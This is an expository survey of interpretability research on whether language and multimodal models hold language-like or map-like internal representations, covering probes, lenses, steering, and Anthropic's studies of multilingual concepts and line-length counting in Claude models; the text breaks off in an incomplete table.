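# Non-linguistic representations in language, image, video and robot models

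## What "linguistic" can mean and how a representation is tested

The first layer of a neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers. Each later layer turns those lists into new ones, and the last layer produces the output, such as a word, a picture or a movement of a robot arm. An internal representation is a pattern in the intermediate numbers that carries information the network can use. These patterns form during training and are not written by engineers, so researchers have to work out by experiment what a given pattern stands for.

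The best-known AI systems of the 2020s learned mostly from text, and many systems that interpret images or control robots have a language model at their core. Such systems may still represent some things in a form unlike language, and a system trained only on video may represent some things in a form like it. "Linguistic" has several meanings that people easily confuse. It also takes care to establish what a pattern of numbers represents, and more to establish what the model does with it.

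### What text carries and what it leaves out

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, has long held that language cannot give a machine a model of the physical world. In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence." They argue that language is good at describing discrete objects, their properties and the relations between them, but bad at describing irregular shapes, the motion of objects or the movements that keep a surfer upright. People can communicate despite these limits because speaker and listener already share an understanding that neither of them got from words, and a model trained only on words lacks it. Some of the essay's details are out of date, such as its claim that the models of 2022 could remember only about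 a paragraph, but the argument about what text contains does not depend on them.

LeCun has since quantified the gap, and IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report of an interview, gives his arithmetic. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word pieces, of about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also makes roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. "A four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs," he told an audience in Paris in July 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. The arithmetic is sound as a count of bytes, but it is weak evidence of how much can be learned from either source, because each moment of vision largely repeats the one before, while writers leave out most repetition.

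LeCun also argues that models should predict an abstract summary of the next video frame that leaves out unpredictable detail, and plan by searching through such summaries in a continuous space instead of through strings of words. A language model outputs a probability for every token in a finite vocabulary, but according to LeCun, nobody knows how to write down a useful probability for every possible next frame of a video. He said this to Google's James Manyika in their published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

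Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued the opposite in March 2023, the day after the company released GPT-4. In an interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network that predicts text well enough has to recover something of the process that produced it. He asked Huang to imagine a detective novel that breaks off just before the culprit's name, where guessing that word more accurately requires a better grasp of the plot. He applied the argument even to colour, saying that a model that has never received an image will still rank red as closer to orange than to blue, because facts about the visible world gradually enter text, and there is a great deal of text. Sutskever granted that vision teaches things that text does not capture, but he denied that there is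 a sharp line between what text can and cannot teach, and spoke of "an exchange rate" between the two.

*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) cites several studies in which text-only models arranged colours much as people do.

*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that a single sensory word in the prompt can move a text-only model's representations closer to those of models trained on images or sound.

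Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, tested how far text prepares a model for vision. They trained sixteen language models from scratch, each on 30 billion tokens from a single kind of source, such as code, law or writing about food. They then attached the same image encoder (a network that turns a picture into vectors) to each model and gave them all the same further training on images. On questions that demand visual judgement, the models with the best scores, all above 42%, were trained on either reasoning-heavy text, such as code and mathematics, or text rich in descriptions of visible things, such as writing on art and food. Perception itself depended more on the encoder and the image training. Text therefore seems to supply much of what a model needs to reason about a scene, but less of what it needs to perceive it.

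*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) treats language as a codebook that a community maintains, in which each word is an index to content held by the listener. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, so a model can recover which entries are close to each other, but text lacks the sensory content behind each entry. The human comparison is with people born blind, who learn what animals look like from talk. Their knowledge agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions but diverges on colour. Sutskever's example is about relations between colours, which text would be expected to carry.

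In their 2022 essay, Browning and LeCun name two kinds of nonlinguistic representation. The first includes images, recordings, graphs and maps, and the second is the distributed know-how in trained neural networks. A large language model is a trained neural network, so by their classification its knowledge comes from language but is nonlinguistic in form. This complicates LeCun's side, and a single word such as "linguistic" cannot describe both the source of the knowledge and its form.

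### Four senses of the word

A representation is linguistic by origin if the model learned it from text, captions or other human language. An example is how a model trained only on text orders colours. You can usually tell whether a representation is linguistic in this sense from the model's training data, without examining its internals, but mixed cases are common. For instance, an encoder trained to match photographs with their captions receives only pixels when it processes a picture, though the captions influenced which features it learned to detect.

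A representation is language-specific if it belongs to one natural language and disappears when the same content is expressed in another. The word for "table" is feminine in French and masculine in German, while English nouns have no grammatical gender. A pattern that tracks French gender would serve no purpose in an English sentence about the same table. Researchers test for language-specific representations by giving a model the same content in several languages and looking for activity that appears in some but not others.

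A representation is nameable if it is tied to a word that the model could output or that a word-based reading tool can recover. For example, if a model has read "The Eiffel Tower is in" and its middle layers already favour "Paris", that activity is nameable. A representation of the exact outline of a coffee stain is not nameable, even though a page of description could approximate the outline.

In the fourth sense, a representation is linguistic if it has a language-like format, meaning that it has discrete parts that recombine by rules. For example, "Ann taught Bob" and "Bob taught Ann" use the same three parts to express two different thoughts.

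The senses come apart in both directions, as four illustrative cases show.

| Case | By origin | Language-specific | Nameable | Language-like format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French noun gender in a text model | Yes | Yes | Through a grammatical term | In part: discrete, but with little to recombine |
| Colour similarity in a text-only model | Yes | Largely not | Yes | No: closeness works as on a map |
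| An infant's inference that a toy is not in this cup, so it is in that one | No | No | Not by the infant | Yes, if the inference uses "not" and "or" |
| Direction of motion in a video model with no text in its training | No | No | Roughly ("left", "up") | No |

People find the infant's case the hardest to accept because it combines wordless thought with a sentence-like format. Xie and Alanwar cite studies in which patients with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, could still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about other people's minds. This is good evidence that thinking can go on without words, but it doesn't show what format the thinking has.

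### Sentences in the head, and maps

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking consists of operations on symbols in an inner code structured like a language. The code is not English or any other spoken language. On Fodor's account, a child must have it before learning a first language, because learning what a first word means requires forming and testing guesses about it, and the child needs some medium to form them in. Fodor and others later added the observation that anyone who can think that Ann taught Bob can also think that Bob taught Ann, which is what one would expect if thoughts are made of parts that can be rearranged.

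Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum revived the hypothesis in *The Best Game in Town* (2022) and turned it into a list of six properties to look for:

- Discrete constituents: the representation of a brown dog has a part for "brown" and a part for "dog", and one can go while the other stays.
- Role-filler independence: the part for Ann is the same part whether she teaches or is taught.
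- Predicate-argument structure: the representation applies a property or relation to particular individuals.
- Logical operators: it has elements that work like "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- Inferential promiscuity: many different kinds of reasoning can draw on it, beyond the task that produced it.
- Abstract content: it can stand for dogs in general, with no particular size, pose or coat.

They draw their evidence from adults, infants and animals. They treat the six properties as a cluster, so a representation can have some and lack others, and its format can be more or less language-like.

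Pictures and maps work differently from language. On a map, distance on the paper stands for distance on the ground, and any piece cut out of it is a smaller map. A picture of a dog has to give the dog some shape and some pose. It also can't leave a choice open, which Browning and LeCun illustrate by asking what "Either Picasso or Twombly" looks like. Maps are better than sentences at representing quantities that vary continuously. A single drawn line can show a coastline more exactly than a very long paragraph can.

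### Reading activations and changing them

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, which process their input as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a coded robot movement. The term comes from text processing, but an image patch is not a word just because it is called a token. The language models Han and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of about 32,000 text tokens and received each picture as 576 further tokens.

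The model keeps a vector for each token, often thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector. Information that one layer writes is therefore available to all later layers, and several layers may write the same information.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to a model's activation vectors. To find out whether a model represents that a scene is indoors, they collect its activations for many photographs labelled indoor or outdoor, find the weighted sum that best separates the two groups, and test it on photographs they held back. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in an easily extracted form.

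A probe can recover information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the information is in one half of the activations and the later layers read only the other half. The probe succeeds, but the information has no effect on what the model does. This can plausibly happen in real models, because a probe that computes a weighted sum of thousands of activations can often pick out a simple fact about the world that the model never uses. If the same kind of probe also works on the raw input, or on a random transformation of it, its success reflects the data rather than anything the network learned to compute.

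A language model's output layer converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that layer to a vector from partway through the model and lists the highest-scoring tokens. A fitting word in the list is good evidence that the activity is nameable, but a list of nonsense is weaker evidence that it is not, because the middle layers may hold the same content in directions that the output layer does not read. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead scores words by an activation's average effect on the model's current or later outputs.

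A sparse autoencoder can turn up candidate representations that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe finds only properties the researcher chose and a lens finds only what the vocabulary can express. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large inventory. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and label the feature. The label is a guess until someone tests it, and the method imposes separate features whether or not the model's own representation divides that way.

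Steering and ablation test whether a model uses a representation. To steer, researchers add a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. To ablate, they remove the component of h along v. If the model's behaviour changes as the supposed content predicts, the direction has a causal role. A null result is harder to interpret, because another layer may supply the same information again. A very large α can produce misleading changes, because it can push activations outside their normal range and break the model in ways unrelated to v.

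The best-known early example is a single neuron that Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2017, in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activity tracked whether a review was favourable. When they fixed its value by hand, the network wrote negative text at zero and positive text at one, as Li and colleagues recount. Sutskever counts this neuron among the findings that persuaded OpenAI that good prediction uncovers hidden facts. A later paper questioned how much the neuron contributes to ordinary prediction, with unclear results. The same question applies to any steering experiment, because a neuron that changes the output when a researcher sets its value may have less effect when the network runs normally.

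### A direction stored as a circle

The tools for testing a representation can give misleading results when its format is continuous. Suppose a model has to represent the direction in which an object moves, as an angle θ. It could store the number of degrees, or it could store cos θ and sin θ, which place each direction at a point on a circle.

The directions 350° and 10° are close together, but as plain numbers they average to 180°, the opposite of the correct answer, 0°. On the circle, 350° is the point (0.985, −0.174) and 10° is (0.985, 0.174). Their average is (0.985, 0), which correctly points to 0°. The circular code keeps neighbouring directions close together, without the artificial break that plain numbers put between 359° and 0°. Opposite directions cancel out, so 90° and 270° average to (0, 0), which has no direction.

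None of the six language-of-thought properties fits this code well. Unlike "brown" and "dog", neither coordinate stands for anything that can be recombined with other thoughts, and the values vary continuously. Researchers call such a curve or surface in activation space a manifold.

A linear probe for the angle in degrees will do badly on such a model, because the angle jumps from 360 to 0 at a point where the code changes smoothly. Two probes, one for cos θ and one for sin θ, recover the direction exactly. Removing one of the two axes leaves a model that can tell left from right but not up from down. No single steering vector turns every direction by 90°, because adding a constant vector shifts the whole circle instead of rotating it. A sparse autoencoder may split the circle into a dozen arcs with a feature for each, which an investigator who expects words can mistake for a small vocabulary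 of directions.

The example also shows that a representation's format is distinct from its origin. A model trained only on text could store the months on a circle of the same kind, with December next to January. Each point would be learned from language and easy to name, but the arrangement would still be map-like.

### What would count as a world model

LeCun complains that language models lack a world model, a term with at least two uses. *From language models to world models*, by the French data-protection authority CNIL, distinguishes between only modelling the world and also envisaging its possible future states. LeCun uses the term in the second sense, in which a world model predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action. According to Gupta and Pruthi's *Beyond World Models* (2026), a world model is usually understood as an internal representation that tracks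 objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. This report combines these ideas and defines a world model as an internal representation of a situation and of how it changes, which the system can use for prediction or planning.

Good behaviour alone cannot show that a network has a representation. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could give the next position in noughts and crosses without error, yet nobody would say that the table models the game. A video generator may likewise produce footage in which balls fall and bounce plausibly, but Gupta and Pruthi treat that as a separate matter from whether anything inside the system tracks the ball.

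So the evidence has to come from inside, and Li and colleagues supply criteria for it. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera α turns the living room w into an input, the first part of the network f₁ turns the input into activations, and the rest turns the activations into motor commands. Let φ(w) be the robot's place on a simple floor plan. The activations contain a model of the room if some simple function g, such as a linear probe, reads that place off them:

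φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

In practice the match will be approximate. The equation is also easy to satisfy in uninteresting ways, so the definition adds three conditions. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could compute the floor plan directly from the camera image. It counts as emergent only if the output does not already contain it, so a representation of sentiment in a network trained to classify sentiment is not emergent. It is causal if changes to the stored position change the motor commands accordingly.

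The condition on learning matters to the disagreement between LeCun and Sutskever. Other researchers have found that probes can read geographical information from the activations of language models. This looks like a map of the world built from text, but simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of such facts, so Li and colleagues argue that more work would be needed to call the map learned. The word counts support Sutskever's claim that text carries the world's structure, but they weaken any claim that the network did something impressive to extract it.

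These criteria cover states but, by design, not actions. To show that a network has a world model in LeCun's sense, researchers would also have to show that it predicts the results of different actions in the same situation, even one absent from its training, and that its choices depend on those predictions.

The standard example so far is the board game Othello. In earlier work with three other researchers, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg trained a transformer on sequences of moves, without giving it the board or the rules, and found that its activations encoded the state of the board at each move. Later studies found that the same network also relies on brittle shortcuts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept this and conclude that a world model may explain only part of a system's behaviour. In a general-purpose language model, they expect at most local world models, which work only on some inputs.

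Even a complete world model might fall short of understanding. Gupta and Pruthi use Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment, in which a vast arrangement of dominoes tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. A model that tracked every domino could predict this and trace it back through the neighbours that also stayed upright, without representing the reason, which is that 641 is prime.

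## Shared concepts and character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial language model that the AI company Anthropic trained on text and released in October 2024. Anthropic's researchers have since traced in detail how it names the opposite of a word in several languages and how it decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. It learned both abilities from text, so they are linguistic in origin. But it relies largely on concepts that belong to no single language to name opposites, and on a curve that represents length in characters to break lines.

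### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the model the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". They traced its answers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a block of neurons, which works on each token separately. The transcoder replaces the neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then calculate how strongly each feature excites or inhibits later ones, and draw the steps from prompt to answer as a graph.

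The graph describes the substitute model, which copies Claude imperfectly, so the team checked their conclusions by changing the activity of the same features in Claude. They say the method satisfactorily explains about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes.

The graphs for the three languages had the same outline. Features for smallness and features for opposites together led to features for largeness. Twenty of the 27 features in these shared groups were active on all three prompts, although only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. Other features tracked the language. In a French sentence, for example, they responded to an opening quotation mark and pushed the output towards a French word.

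Lindsey and colleagues then swapped the parts of this computation one at a time. When they suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the sentence. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the features that detect the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

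The synonym swap required pushing the features to unnatural levels. The push went up to six times their normal activity, and the answer changed at about four times in each language. Random damage from such a strong push would be unlikely to produce a correct Chinese synonym from features collected in English, so this is good evidence that the three languages share this mechanism.

To see how general the sharing is, the team had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If two versions each activated 100 features and shared 40, the overlap would be 40 out of 160, or 25%. Unrelated paragraphs served as the baseline. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low near the input and output. This fits a three-stage account in which the model maps its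 input into a shared concept space, works on it there, and maps the result into the output language. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) traces this account to several earlier studies.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. The difference was most noticeable for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs with different writing systems. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, especially since they may differ in other ways.

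Anthropic also suggests that the model has a kind of universal "language of thought". The swaps give this some support, because "opposite" and "small" behave like discrete constituents: researchers can replace either one and keep the other. The swaps do not test the other properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list, such as whether a concept stays the same when it changes roles. They are still better evidence of a language-like format than the separation between features, which the transcoder imposes just as a sparse autoencoder does.

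### Whether the shared space is English

English still has an advantage in the circuit. The shared features for saying something large connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which rely more on additional features specific to a word and language. The features for an English quotation mark promote "large" indirectly, by suppressing features that would inhibit the English word and promote its equivalents in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the middle of the model is multilingual, with English as the default output.

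Some earlier work suggested a larger role for English. In 2024 Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to models including Llama-2, which Meta trained mostly on English, and found that English words appeared in the middle layers before words in the target language did. One reading is that such a model translates the question into English, works out the answer and translates it back.

That reading depends heavily on the method used. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares three methods on the same activations, across up to 12 models and 27 languages: the ordinary logit lens, a "tuned" lens that first learns a correction for each layer, and a statistical model of where activations for each language tend to lie. In the later-middle layers of Llama-3.1, the ordinary lens still gave English a large share, while the statistical model already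 favoured the language of the question. For Apertus, a more multilingual model, both methods found little English.

The disagreement makes sense because English words may be the easiest for the output layer to produce even when the activation is not specifically English. The statistical model, in turn, may wrongly label a script or a way of splitting words as a language. Bayazit and colleagues treat each method as a partial view and do not choose between them.

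Training a model without English is a more direct test. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They also trained one on equal parts of the other four languages. For each feature f they measured how evenly its activity was spread over the languages, using the entropy

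H(f) = −Σ p(l) log p(l)

where p(l) is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language l. After scaling, a feature that responds to one language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all scores 1. The scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, and the model without English followed the same pattern.

A shared space therefore does not require English. Harrasse and colleagues also call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture, which is hard to reconcile with their own four-layer models, where the pattern was absent. Their score would also count a feature for commas or digits as multilingual, even though it carries no shared meaning.

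How much languages share may vary with the content. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites one study that found a single direction for refusing requests that works across languages, and another that found features for negation that languages share only weakly. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers changed a model's output language and the concept it expressed independently, consistent with the swaps in Claude. Together, these studies support a substantial shared space, but not one that holds everything a model knows or treats all languages equally.

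### Counting characters in a line

Besides concepts that have their own words, such as "small" and "opposite", Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks a quantity that the text never states, the number of characters since the last line break. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so learning where lines end helps a model predict the next token. But the model receives each token as an integer, without the token's length or a view of the page. Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned the state of an Othello board from lists of moves, had already made it plausible that a network could reconstruct a spatial layout it never receives.

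Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a paper that Anthropic first put online in October 2025, worked out how the model does it. One of their prompts has a width limit of 50 characters, and its last line so far is:

`element with atomic number 13, also called`

The line is 42 characters long, which leaves 8. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs 9 characters including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs only 4 and fits. The prompt does not state the limit, so the model has to estimate it from earlier lines, where each break shows that one word fitted and the next did not.

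To predict a line break, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the width of earlier lines and the length of the next word. By the third line, it put breaks in the right places with high probability at every width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters.

### A curve for the count

A linear probe on activations after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Despite this close fit, the model does not store the count along one straight direction with larger numbers further out. The researchers started with probes of this kind and made little progress until they looked at sparse features.

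Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to different ranges of character counts within a line. The ranges overlap and grow wider as the count rises. On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, two features were active, one for counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other for roughly 45 to 65. The researchers compare the features to place cells, neurons in mammals that fire when the animal is at a certain location.

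Next they averaged the model's activations at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and looked for the directions in which the 150 averages differed most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation, and within them the averages formed a continuous, twisting curve, partly like a helix. Each of the ten features points to a place on or near this curve. A count between two of these places activates the neighbouring features in proportion to how close they are. The features and the curve describe the same thing, but the curve is simpler and shows what happens to the count later.

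A curve is also a sensible way to store the count. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable points would need either a very large range of values or very small gaps between neighbours. Giving each count its own direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps nearby counts similar and most distant counts well apart, though it also produces ripples that make some distant counts slightly similar.

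The attention heads in the first two layers build most of the curve. In effect, a head estimates how many tokens have passed since the line break, multiplies that by an average token length of about four characters, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads over two layers reach 0.97.

### Comparing the count with the line width

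The model stores each line's width in a similar curved code on the line-break token that ends the line. An attention head then compares that width with the current count. The head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. The more closely a key lines up with the query, the more the head reads from that key's token.

At first, the cosine similarity between the vectors for count and width reaches only about 0.25, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The head's weights rotate the two curves so that the similarity rises almost to 1, and each count best matches a width slightly larger than it. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

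A simplified example shows why the curvature matters. Suppose the model stored both the line width and the character count as angles on a circle, as with directions of motion, at 2° per character. A width of 50 is then at 100° and a count of 42 is at 84°. An attention head that turns the count forward by 16° lines the two up, for a score of cos 0° = 1. A count of 20 turns to 56°, which is 44° short, so the score is cos 44°, or about 0.72. At any width, the score peaks with eight characters left. If the model instead stored each number as a distance along a straight line, the score would be their product, which is 20 × 50 = 1,000 at a count of 20 and 42 × 50 = 2,100 at a count of 42. The score would keep rising after the count passed the line width, with no peak to mark where to stop.

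Claude 3.5 Haiku measures the space left on a line using sets of about three attention heads with different offsets. Each head alone produces similar outputs for some different distances. One head's output, for example, is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The combined output of a set distinguishes these distances.

### The decision to break

Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters left, i, and the length of the next word, j, along nearly perpendicular directions. The word fits if i − j is zero or more. Because the directions are nearly perpendicular, a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. With 8 characters left, "tin" fits (8 − 4 = 4) and "aluminum" does not (8 − 9 = −1).

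On real text, such a boundary scored 0.91 at separating breaks from non-breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good, but it leaves part of the decision unexplained, such as how the model handles words that span several tokens.

Words come in at this last step. In the aluminum prompt, the feature that most strongly predicts the line break receives input from a feature for saying "aluminum" and from one that signals the approaching edge, so it combines a word with something more like a measurement. The count could also be put into words, and the word "forty" can surface when a model is told to count silently, but the line-breaking mechanism needs only the position on the curve and doesn't require a number word at any step.

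### Changing the count and fooling it

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed it at one early layer by deleting the subspace that holds the count. They compared the effect with that of deleting a random subspace of the same size. Prediction became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

They also changed the count directly. At the end of the aluminum prompt they took the activation a, subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

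a′ = a − μ(42) + μ(c)

They did this in three neighbouring early layers and adjusted the previous token to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line, as did a similar edit to the number of characters left. The count therefore affects Claude's output.

The "visual illusion" test started from an oddity in the training data. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attended to the string `@@` instead. In records of code changes, `@@` marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. When the researchers inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads' attention shifted toward it and the model stopped predicting a line break.

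They then tried 180 different two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few that lowered it sharply looked mostly like code or delimiters. Strings that disrupted the heads' attention more also tended to change the prediction more. The comparison with human illusions is loose, but the test was demanding because the researchers used their account of the mechanism to predict an error that the model's ordinary behaviour would not suggest.

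### Looking for the curve in open models

All of this evidence comes from one company's study of its own model, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the same structure in models anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested how well each model predicted the line breaks and where a probe could recover the character count.

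No version of GPT-2, including the largest, predicted more than 19.7% of line breaks. Pythia-410m, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2, predicted 63.8%, and Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9%, so exposure to text with fixed line widths probably matters more than size. The better models also had smooth, ordered curves. The table summarises these by how well the best probe could read the character count and how much of the variation three directions captured.

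| Model | Layer of best probe | R² of best probe | Variation in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The count was easiest to read in later layers than in Claude, never in the first two, and the curves needed fewer dimensions than Claude's. Gemma-3-4B may still represent the count despite its low value, because Gemma-3 models predicted between 64% and 75% of line breaks and a linear probe can miss a curved representation.

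Sinii and Balagansky changed nothing inside the models, so they cannot say whether the models use these curves. They also used a single line width of 150 characters, so the count and the space remaining always add up to 150, and a probe for one will also succeed by reading the other. Anthropic's researchers avoided this problem by varying the width.

Software that labels features by describing the text on which they are active did poorly on the features that make up the curves. One feature in Llama 3.1 was most active around character 62 of a line, and one in Gemma-2 around character 69, but the descriptions of features like these often sounded plausible while missing their role in counting. The label "about 62 characters into the line" would be accurate for the Llama feature, but the words on which it is active give little hint of this. Anthropic's researchers had the same trouble when they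 read examples themselves. They saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on text with controlled widths.

Other ordered quantities follow the pattern only partly. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) studied bracket nesting, code indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. Table columns lay mostly along a one-dimensional curve, while indentation needed two or three dimensions. The size of numbers formed no orderly curve, although a probe could partly recover it.

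Bassi and Tomar also classify bracket nesting as a one-dimensional curve, but the evidence is thin. Their probes correctly identified the depth of new examples only 53% to 57% of the time. In the smaller Gemma model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, which looks more like a distinction between "outside" and "inside" than a measure of depth. Probes lost much of their accuracy when Bassi and Tomar replaced the relevant directions, but the researchers did not test whether the models' output changed.

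## How much of a language model's activity is tied to words

Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line by tracking its position on a curve, without using number words at any step. This one mechanism doesn't show how common such activity is. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to separate activity tied to words from the rest, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that directions tied to words account for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations, but strongly influence what it reports and how it reasons.

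### Turning an activation into a list of words

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from a small change δ to the activation h at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and at later positions t′. If δ is small enough, a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes the effect:

change in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] δ

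A Jacobian from one prompt reflects what the model is doing in that prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, for example, activity that stands for "spider" may mainly raise the score of "8". Over many other texts, the same activity should more often favour the word "spider" itself. The researchers therefore averaged the Jacobian over positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text like that used in the first stage of training:

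J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

This gives one square matrix per layer. To apply the lens, they multiply an activation by that matrix, rescale the result as the model does before its output layer, and multiply by the output matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W · norm(J(ℓ) h)

The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to produce now or later. Each row of W J(ℓ) is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token, called that token's J-lens vector. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took the derivatives of the next-to-last layer instead of the last, which gave slightly better results.

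The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J(ℓ) changes nothing, so it assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. This is roughly true only near the output. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier ones. The tuned lens, which applies learned corrections, ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onward, because it is trained to predict the final output.

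Even the J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Recognisable concepts appear between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. After that, the lens mostly shows the next token.

### Less than a tenth of the variance

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so with enough J-lens vectors you could rebuild any activation exactly. To make the idea of word-tied activity informative, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues allow only a few vectors, each in a positive amount:

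h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with every c ≥ 0 and k usually no more than 25

The J-space is the set of all such sums. An algorithm picks the words and amounts that best approximate a given activation. The resulting sum is the activation's J-space component, and the rest of the activation is the remainder. The figure of 25 comes from adding vectors until another one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would.

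In the layers where the lens works, the J-space component explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations, beyond what the same number of random directions explained. To get a vector for an individual concept, the researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about" and the concept's name, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6–7% of this vector's variance, so even a concept with an ordinary name is represented mostly in directions that the lens does not tie to a few words.

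### What the word-tied part does

To test what this small component does, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" vector with an equal component along the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". They repeated the swap in 14 categories, substituting items that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. They used either the J-lens vectors or one part of the concept vectors.

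They also tested reasoning with questions such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens at intermediate layers. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". For 90 such questions, they built a vector for the unspoken concept from average activations rather than the lens, and split it into a J-space component and a remainder.

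| Test and criterion for success | J-lens vectors | J-space component | Remainder | Remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
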